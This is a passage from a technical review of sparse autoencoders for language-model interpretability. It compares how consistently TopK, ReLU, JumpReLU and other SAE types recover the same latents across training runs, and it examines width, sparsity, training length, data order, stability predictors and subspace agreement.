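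where $\bar z_2$ is the average value of the second latent, and its lowest value is zero. Suppose that the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the fraction is always −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents in this form. It can split dogs into separate breeds, or let the labrador latent take over from the dog latent on labradors, as in absorption.

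Hierarchies of this kind also violate the positive theorem's requirement of varied data. If the labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is, any two inputs that share the labrador latent also share the dog latent. A run could then add some of the dog direction to the labrador latent's decoder vector and reduce the dog latent's value to compensate. As long as that value stays positive, the reconstruction and the number of active latents don't change, so both versions are equally good under TopK.

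Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on 3,700 frequently active latents of a GPT-2 SAE trained with an L1 penalty and found no violations among their roughly 14 million ordered pairs. Training had apparently removed strict hierarchies. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and two quite different dictionaries could both satisfy it.

Local optima disappear if the dictionary is wide enough. Dorrell shows that for $N$ activations, $N(N+1)/2$ latents are enough to reformulate the optimization problem as a convex one, which would mean about $10^{17}$ latents for 500 million tokens. One of the global optima at that width gives every activation its own latent, so runs that agreed on it would only produce a copy of the data, not a list of the model's features.

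## TopK versus ReLU sparsity and agreement between runs

Song and colleagues used the uniqueness theorem to argue for TopK, and TopK SAEs also agreed best between runs in their experiments on language models. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Later experiments support their result for ReLU but not for Gated SAEs. ReLU SAEs probably agreed so poorly in Song and colleagues' study because of dead latents.

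### Two opposite rankings

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of two models, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2 2B. P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into a penalty that is closer to a count of active latents. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested dictionaries, so the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself. The table gives the PW-MCC for each type.

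| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK leads on both models and ReLU comes last on both.

*Position* wrongly attributes a TopK result to ReLU SAEs, which hides its conflict with the earlier study. Song and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose for the claim that overlap between runs can be as low as 30% for "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. But the two Llama 3 8B SAEs that produced this figure used TopK, and the 30% is the best-known example of TopK runs disagreeing. A reader of *Position* could therefore wrongly conclude that both studies found ReLU unreliable and that TopK is the remedy.

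### What agreement costs in reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary for several values of $k$ at once, so the few strongest latents must give a good reconstruction on their own. The cutoffs for stable and unstable latents are again 95% and 5%.

| SAE type | $k$ or mean L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
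|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
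| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With slightly more than 60 latents active per token, ReLU's share of stable latents is 29 percentage points higher than TopK's, and it has almost no unstable ones. But it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK, so its squared error is about 55% larger. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

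Poorer reconstruction doesn't account for the whole difference, however. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with $k = 32$ explain nearly the same variance, but the share of stable latents is still 14 points higher for ReLU. The ReLU SAE is less sparse in this comparison, since it needs almost three times as many active latents to reach the same reconstruction.

Two other activation rules can produce more stable latents than TopK with little or no loss of explained variance. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains the same amount of variance as TopK with $k = 80$, but its share of stable latents is 10 points higher and it has a third as many unstable ones. In very sparse SAEs, with about 30 active latents, JumpReLU is no more stable than TopK and reconstructs worse. At $k = 64$, HierarchicalTopK explains 1.6 points less variance than TopK, but its share of stable latents is 19 points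 higher. JumpReLU's 10-point lead is the least certain of these differences, because the same study gives two figures for one TopK setting that differ by 7.5 points. ReLU's lead over TopK is far too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

Changing the loss instead of the sparsity rule leads to a similar trade-off. If $r$ is the error vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on

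$$r^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error. Raising $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This can reduce the share of unstable latents, but it lowers explained variance considerably. Some of that loss is inevitable, because explained variance is computed from the ordinary squared error, which the SAE no longer minimises. The trade-off can be avoided, however, since the same study combined latents from several runs into one dictionary with few unstable latents and high explained variance.

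### The comparison on more models

Both studies that favour ReLU used GPT-2, which might be a special case. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five sparsity rules on eight models, including the two that Song and colleagues used. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of each model, with four latents per dimension and a target of about 64 active latents. They matched latents by nearest decoder vector with the usual threshold of 0.7. The table gives the shared percentage of live latents for seven of the models.

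| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 78.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.2 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 60.9 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 27.8 | 69.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 58.0 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 71.3 |

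Agreement between runs is 13 to 31 points higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs in these models, and it is also higher for ReLU in the eighth, Gemma-2 9B. Differences in sparsity don't explain this result. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the ReLU SAEs used only 49 to 55 latents per token, which may have raised their agreement, but in Qwen and Gemma-2 2B they used about 74, more than TopK, and still led by 23 and 13 points.

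The Gated SAEs do not have this advantage. They are within six points of TopK in every row except Qwen, where one of the three training runs diverged. Paulo and Belrose ranked Gated above TopK, while Song and colleagues ranked it below, so its ranking seems to depend on the set-up.

These percentages cover only live latents, which Delisle and Tan define as those that fire on roughly one token in a thousand or more. This cutoff excludes many rare latents as well as dead ones. If half of the ReLU latents in GPT-2 fell below it, the shared ones would make up only 39% of the whole dictionary, compared with 45% for TopK. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues do not have this limitation, because they cover all 16,384 latents. Only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE were unstable, so it can have contained few, if any, dead latents with arbitrary directions.

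### Why the rankings might conflict

The two studies rank TopK and ReLU in opposite orders even on the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain the conflict. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues scored TopK at 0.82 and ReLU at 0.47, while Delisle and Tan found 49% of latents shared for TopK and 78% for ReLU. Both used the residual stream, though at slightly different depths. The rankings conflict in the same way on Gemma-2 2B.

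The difference between a mean and a shared fraction is also an unlikely explanation. If $s(\theta)$ is the fraction of latents whose match has a cosine similarity of at least $\theta$, and no similarity is negative, then

$$\text{mean similarity} = \int_0^1 s(\theta)\, d\theta$$

An SAE type with a higher shared fraction at every threshold must therefore also have the higher mean. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found ReLU more stable than TopK throughout. This is strong evidence that ReLU would also have had the higher mean, but not proof, because they plotted stable and unstable fractions rather than $s(\theta)$ itself.

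The way Song and colleagues chose their settings could have contributed to TopK's lead. For each type of autoencoder, they tried several levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the types weren't compared at equal sparsity. On Pythia-160M, TopK did best at $k = 20$, and TopK runs agree more when $k$ is small. ReLU did best with the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have raised its score. But on Gemma-2 2B, the best settings for both types lay inside the range they tried, and TopK still led 0.79 to 0.57. In the GPT-2 comparison, TopK was behind despite a small $k$, with 62% stable latents at $k = 32$ compared with 81% for ReLU at an L0 of 62.

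Dead latents are a better explanation for the difference in scores, because each one lowers the PW-MCC however well the live latents agree. Song and colleagues report that the similarities in their ReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M peak at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. JumpReLU also had many dead latents on that model, and both types scored below 0.5. TopK and Gated had few dead latents and scored above 0.7.

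If live ReLU latents agreed as well as TopK latents do, at 0.82, roughly half of the dictionary would have to be dead to lower the mean to 0.47. This assumes that dead latents match only as well as random directions, which have a similarity of about 0.15 in a dictionary of this size. If live ReLU latents agreed better than TopK latents, the dead share would have to be even larger. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found about 20% dead latents in ordinary ReLU SAEs at the same layers of the same two models, but with only about 4,000 latents. A 20% share would lower the mean to about 0.69, less than half of the drop. Very rare latents could account for some of the rest, because the ReLU SAEs also had an unusually large number of them and they contributed little to the score.

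How much dead latents affect a given type of SAE may depend on the training recipe. Gerasimov and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs without such a loss and still had few dead latents. However, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, raising $k$ to 256 on Pythia-70M left only 21% of TopK latents live and 3.4% stable.

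The experiments on other SAEs therefore rule out the choice of model and make the choice of measure an unlikely cause, but they test dead latents only indirectly. ReLU led when dead latents were absent or excluded, but this doesn't show that it would have led in the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained. Recomputing the PW-MCC of those SAEs with live latents only would test this directly and require no new training. Width could also matter, because Delisle and Tan used 3,072 latents on Pythia-160M, less than a fifth as many as Song and colleagues, and a wider ReLU SAE might have a larger share of dead latents. Width alone doesn't reverse the ranking, though, because ReLU led on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents.

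### Why TopK runs might disagree more

TopK's discontinuity, which Paulo and Belrose suggested as a cause of its lower agreement between runs, is probably not the main cause. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, because a latent's value jumps from zero to its threshold, yet in the GPT-2 comparison it had far fewer unstable latents than TopK at similar sparsity.

The studies use the name JumpReLU for different training methods, and its varying position relative to TopK makes more sense if stability mainly depends on whether training penalises large activations. Gerasimov and colleagues describe their version as including an L1-style penalty, and it was more stable than TopK. The other two versions do not penalise activation size. Delisle and Tan control sparsity by resetting the thresholds at intervals, and their version agrees about as well as TopK. Song and colleagues penalise deviations from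 a target number of active latents, and their version scored below TopK on both models.

Delisle and Tan prove, for a simple case, that TopK leaves many solutions equally good. Suppose that every activation is a positive multiple of one direction, $x = a v$, where $v$ has length one. One latent with decoder vector $v$ and value $a$ reconstructs it perfectly. So do two latents with decoder vectors

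$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $v$, if each latent takes the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The parts along $u$ cancel and the parts along $v$ add up to $a v$. At an angle of 60 degrees, each latent has the value $a$. A second run could use another direction $u'$ at right angles to both $u$ and $v$. Each latent of the first run would then have a cosine similarity of only $\cos^2\theta = 0.25$ to the latents of the second, although both runs reconstruct every activation perfectly. As long as $k$ is at least 2, TopK has no reason to prefer any of these solutions.

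An L1 penalty does. The single latent has a total activation of $a$, while the pair at 60 degrees has a total of $2a$. More generally, if the decoder vectors have length one, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x \rVert \le \sum_j z_j$$

for any exact reconstruction, with equality only if every active latent points along $x$. Latents that partly cancel each other therefore always cost more than latents that don't.

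The same effect occurs with two latents that fire together. In the toy SAE from the first section, the latents' values for $(3,1)$ add up to 4. After the 45-degree rotation, with decoder vectors of length one, they add up to 4.24. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the original dictionary, while the TopK loss with $k = 2$ is the same for both. For activations like $(3,3)$, the L1 penalty would be lower for the rotated dictionary. The choice between the two dictionaries therefore depends on the data with an L1 penalty, but on the seed with TopK.

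This would also explain why SAEs that agree more between runs tend to reconstruct less accurately. The penalty that favours one dictionary over another also shrinks the activations, which increases the error even if the directions are right. Gated SAEs avoid the shrinkage by penalising only the gate, but this leaves the sizes of the activations unpenalised. Delisle and Tan propose that this is why Gated SAEs can depend on the seed, as TopK SAEs do.

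The proof covers only activations along a single line, but real dictionaries must represent many features at once. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the shared fraction from 46% to 57%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This is the best direct evidence that the mechanism matters for whole dictionaries. The fraction is still well below the 78% for ReLU, so either the added penalty was too weak or something else about TopK also reduces agreement.

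Brzozowski and Chung identify another source of disagreement, which affects both ReLU and TopK dictionaries. Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder and decoder vectors drift apart, which gives runs more ways to differ. Forcing the dot product of the two vectors to equal 1 made both types of dictionary more similar between runs, so this drift is unlikely to be the main reason ReLU runs agree more than TopK runs.

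## Firing frequency, dictionary width and training length as predictors

The sparsity rule changes how many latents recur across runs, but knowing the rule isn't enough to identify which ones. Rare latents have few examples from which to learn their directions, and firing frequency does help predict which latents recur. However, it is a weak predictor for any individual latent, and other statistics from a single run predict recurrence much better.

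### Frequent latents agree more, up to a point

Song and colleagues grouped the latents of a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M by how often they fired, then averaged the cosine similarity between each group's latents and their matches in another run.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
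| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Mean similarity rises from each row to the next, but the first and last rows together contain only 1% of the latents. The means of the middle three rows range from 0.742 to 0.888, and the spread within each row is larger than the gap to the next. Differences between rows account for only about 6% of the variance in similarity, as calculated from these figures.

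Song and colleagues explain the trend by how unevenly language uses its features. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare, and they assume that features behave similarly. To see how an SAE divides its latents in such a case, they generated artificial data from 800 true features in ten clusters of 80. Each data point drew its features from one cluster, and the $i$-th cluster came up with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. An SAE of width $n = 80$ then assigned to cluster $i$ roughly

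$$D_i = n\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

latents. Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. By this formula, the most common cluster supplies 34% of the data but gets 47% of the latents, about 38 of them. The rarest supplies 3.4% and gets one or two latents.

The local redundancy factor compares this number with the number of true features in the cluster, $d$:

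$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{d}$$

A cluster has too few latents for its features when $R_i$ is below 1 and more than it needs when $R_i$ is above 1. In the example, $R_i$ falls from 0.47 for the most common cluster to 0.02 for the rarest, and the SAE recovered the true features of common clusters better than those of rare ones. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, similarity between runs also rose with frequency.

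On this account, agreement may stop rising with frequency once $R_i$ exceeds 1, because a common cluster should then have the same selection ambiguity as a dictionary with surplus width. No cluster in the first simulation reached that point. Nobody can calculate $R_i$ for a real language model, because $d$ is unknown.

In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs for Pythia's sixth MLP, the latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, the trend tended to reverse. Many unmatched latents fired more often than latents with counterparts in every run, and latents with higher similarity across runs tended to fire less often. Spare latents in common clusters could produce this pattern, but Paulo and Belrose didn't test that explanation.

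In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable latents on 0.44%. Since 64 of the 16,384 latents fire on each token, the average over the whole dictionary is 0.39%, so the middle group, between the two cutoffs, averages about 0.38%. Frequency therefore separates the unstable latents from the rest, but hardly separates the middle group from the stable one. Unstable latents aren't especially rare in absolute terms. Their average is 1,800 firings per million tokens, which would fall in the second-highest row of Song and colleagues' table, although a few very frequent latents may pull this average up.

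### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs just to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether statistics from one run can identify these latents without the other runs. The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds and a billion training tokens. It used logistic regression, which combines several statistics into one weighted score, to distinguish latents with matches in both other runs from latents with matches in neither.

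The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With all six statistics, the AUROC was 0.869.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Mean cosine similarity to the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.837 |
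| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in squared error when the latent is set to zero, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activation | Average value when the latent fires | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | Fraction of tokens on which the latent fires | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | The constant added before TopK | 0.545 | 0.865 |

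Firing frequency is a weak predictor here, and removing it from the full set of predictors does not worsen the predictions. This is partly because the paper excludes any latent that fired fewer than 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens (about 76 times per million), so that the classifier can't succeed merely by spotting dead latents. The same rule would remove the two lowest rows of Song and colleagues' table, where agreement was worst. Frequency may therefore matter mainly for very rare latents.

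Crowded latents recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. The paper's original hypothesis was the opposite, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. One explanation given in the paper is that crowded regions represent important concepts to which every run devotes many latents, whereas isolated latents are often accidents of initialisation.

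The result could also be an artefact, since crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarities between decoder vectors. As a control, the authors applied a random rotation to the other run's dictionary, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first. No latent then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the latents with the highest similarities as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

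The rotation also moves the other run's crowded regions away from those of the first run, so it does not rule out that a crowded latent in the unrotated dictionaries might pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. A second check tested this by comparing activations. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a latent and its second-best match had a median of at most 0.03. The correlation between matched latents was higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). The matches therefore seem to be real counterparts rather than arbitrary directions in a region that both runs cover.

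The classifier also works on models it was not fitted on. The table compares it with classifiers fitted on each model's own labels.

| Target model | Fitted on Pythia-70M | Fitted on the target | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 1 billion tokens | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M, 500 million tokens | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 million tokens | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

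These scores require rescaling each statistic using its mean and spread in the target SAE, which takes no extra training runs. Without rescaling, the AUROC on GPT-2 is 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction contributions vary 142 times as much as in Pythia-70M and outweigh the other statistics.

Firing frequency alone predicts which latents are stable no better than chance on GPT-2. This result may be compatible with the average frequencies of 0.18% and 0.44% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for the same model. A few very frequent stable latents can raise an average without changing how most latents rank, and the AUROC depends only on ranks. The two studies also used different layers, widths and texts.

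The classifier transfers less well between training lengths. When fitted on SAEs trained for 50 million tokens and applied to the same runs after a billion, it scored at most 0.697. The task is also easier than classifying every latent in a dictionary, because it excludes latents that recur in only one of the other two runs. A researcher could use the classifier's output to decide which latents to study first, but with a score of 0.869 it still ranks about one in eight pairs of a stable and an unstable latent in the wrong order.

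### Wider dictionaries and more active latents

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between TopK runs on Pythia-160M fell as they increased either the width or $k$. In later results, overlap also fell as $k$ increased, but the effect of width was mixed.

The decline in stability that Gerasimov and colleagues saw on GPT-2 between $k = 32$ and $k = 80$ continues at higher values. In the Pythia-70M experiment, 64.2% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 55.7% at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Dead latents explain only part of this drop, because only about 16% of the live latents at $k = 256$ were stable. The drop also remains with a lower matching threshold. When the threshold was set separately for each $k$, just high enough to exclude 95% of chance matches, no more than 15% of latents had matches at $k = 256$, compared with at least 66% at the lower values.

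The SAE with $k = 256$ was barely sparse. If all 256 latents active on each token come from the 21% that stayed live, each live latent fires on roughly one token in seven on average, compared with one in 125 at $k = 64$. Because the model has only 512 dimensions, $k = 256$ is also the largest value at which almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about the much smaller values of $k$, relative to the dimension, that researchers normally use.

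The effect of width depends on the model and the layer. The table gives the percentage of stable latents in the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
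| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1 | 52.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 50.9 |

Wider SAEs tend to agree less across runs, but there are large exceptions. The stable share falls from the narrowest to the widest SAE in seven of the nine rows, though by less than two points in two of those seven. At layer 4 it rises in both GPT-2 and Pythia, by 21 points in Pythia. Gemma is the only model in which it falls consistently across layers.

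Insufficient training may explain some of the decline. All these SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so with the same $k$, the average latent in a dictionary four times as wide gets a quarter as many examples. Liu tested widths on Pythia-410M from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many dimensions they use. With enough training, every width reached a similar mean maximum cosine similarity relative to chance, including widths above the threshold where agreement between runs had seemed to disappear. The share of stable latents could still differ between widths with similar means, so this doesn't rule out a lasting effect of width.

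### Agreement lags behind reconstruction

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents resemble those of another run. In Liu's small arithmetic transformer, the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when the decoder vectors of two TopK runs were still no more alike than random vectors. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, so stopping when the loss levelled off would have missed the eventual agreement.

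SAEs for language models show a similar delay. In the Pythia-70M experiment, stable latents made up 15% of the labelled latents after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In Song and colleagues' runs, BatchTopK's PW-MCC started below that of Gated SAEs, overtook it, and was still rising after 250,000 steps. Comparisons between SAE types can therefore depend on when training stops.

Absorption, in which specific latents take over from a general one, gets worse as training continues, while overlap between runs improves. Paulo and Belrose therefore conclude that absorption is probably not the main reason why runs differ.

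Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much data SAEs need for their reconstruction and their individual latents to converge. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs of the same type trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference early in training. One ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents recovered 99.3% of the language model's performance after 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million, although it used about 1,300 latents per token, which makes reconstruction easy. Individual latents took much longer to approach those of the reference. The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B, where "shared" means matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule and "same partner" means matched under that rule without its threshold.

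| SAE type | Activations | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

These percentages measure how closely a short run approaches one particular long run, not agreement between seeds. The runs probably also started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were independent. One of those pairs has a similarity below 0.2. A shared start would explain why both matchings give most latents the same partner even when the paired directions are dissimilar. The rise in the last column is more informative,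 because latents that had merely drifted away from a common start would become less similar with training.

Repeating a small sample doesn't seem to make runs as consistent as training on new data does. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as matched only if its nearest decoder vector in the other run had an absolute cosine above 0.9. With 16,384 latents and 200 million activations, 19.8% of latents had a match in a run with another seed. With 2,048 latents and half as much data, 30.7% did. When Li showed each SAE the same 12,288 activations about 2,700 times, the share was 0.004% for the wider SAE and 0.34% for the narrower one. These runs were shorter, at 33 million presentations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The wider SAE also had more latents than distinct activations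 to learn from.

More training data doesn't remove all disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the remaining instability. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable latents after a billion tokens, fires about 18 million times in 10 billion. That is more than any latent in the second-highest row had fired in Song and colleagues' SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens. Those latents had fired between 0.6 and 13 million times and already had a mean similarity of 0.888.

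### The order of the data

Most of these studies give every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes the runs more alike. Li's experiment, which varied the order, suggests how large this effect could be. Six of the runs differed in both initial weights and data order, and these produced the 19.8% overlap. Two others started from the same weights, and so with identical dictionaries, but received the data in different orders. After 200 million activations, only 30.0% of their latents still had a match above 0.9.

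Each run shuffled its activations only within blocks of a million, so all runs went through the text in roughly the same order. Even so, 70% of latents lost their close match, and also varying the starting weights raised this only to about 80%. These differences did not show up in reconstruction, as the SAEs left 10.90% to 10.94% of the variance at that layer unexplained in all eight runs.

Li trained only one pair with shared weights, and no runs with different weights and the same data order, so the effects of weights and order can't be fully separated. The threshold of 0.9 is also much stricter than the usual 0.7. Still, two teams that shuffled their data independently should expect fewer shared latents than the fixed-order studies found.

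## Subspaces that recur when single latents do not

Some latents fail to reappear in other runs even after 10 billion training tokens. The other runs may have missed what these latents represent, or they may represent it with different latents that together cover the same directions. Comparing latents one at a time does not distinguish these cases, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span.

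The subspace spanned by a group of latents consists of all weighted sums of their decoder vectors. Let $X_B$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors of a group in run B, and let $P_A$ be the projection onto the subspace spanned by a group in run A. The subspace agreement is

$$\frac{\lVert P_A X_B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_B \rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. This is the share of the squared length of B's vectors that lies in A's subspace. It is 1 if all of B's vectors lie in that subspace and 0 if they are all at right angles to it. When each group has only one latent, it equals the squared cosine similarity.

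### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a feature fills a plane, and an SAE represents it with three latents whose decoder vectors point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Latents cannot take negative values, so two could not reach every point of the plane, but these three can. A second run has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other run, so its best cosine similarity is 0.5 and the runs share no latents. But both sets span the plane, so their subspace agreement is 1. For the activation $(1, 0)$, the first run uses its latent at 0 degrees with value 1, while the second uses its latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each with value 1, and their vertical parts cancel.

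Training determines the subspace but not the latents that span it, which is called basis ambiguity. Whether it occurs depends on the data and the sparsity rule. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set has an advantage. If they cluster at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first set needs only one latent per activation. An L1 penalty would then favour the first set, but TopK with $k = 2$ would not.

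A rotation of 60 degrees is the extreme case. After a random rotation, each latent's nearest counterpart is 0 to 60 degrees away, and anything up to about 46 degrees counts as a match, so each latent would still have a match 76% of the time. For rotation to leave nearly all latents unmatched, the subspace usually needs many more than two dimensions.

Subspace agreement also ignores signs. Suppose one run has latents only at 0 and 120 degrees, and another has them only at 180 and 300. Both pairs span the plane, so the agreement score is 1. But the first pair can only produce vectors between 0 and 120 degrees, and the second only vectors between 180 and 300, so they can't represent any of the same nonzero activations.

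*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) examines autoencoders with no sparsity rule, only an encoder matrix $W_1$ and a decoder matrix $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing these with $GW_1$ and $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. Training therefore finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but not the individual directions of greatest variation. An L2 penalty on the weights restricts $G$ to rotations and reflections. The left singular vectors of the decoder matrix then give the directions of greatest variation, but the individual latents can still rotate. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the training procedure determines which $G$ a linear autoencoder ends up with.

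A sparsity rule removes much of the freedom in choosing latents, because mixing latents usually makes more of them active. The remaining freedom is to choose among sets of latents that satisfy the rule equally well. Even a one-dimensional feature can leave some of this freedom, as in the pairs of partly cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan describe.

### Where unstable latents point

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for basis ambiguity in their 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy, using the effective rank. If the matrix of decoder vectors has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then

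$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If the vectors extend equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $r$. If a few directions dominate, the effective rank is closer to the number of dominant directions. Larger sets of vectors tend to have higher effective ranks, so the study compared samples of equal size.

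| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 dimensions | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

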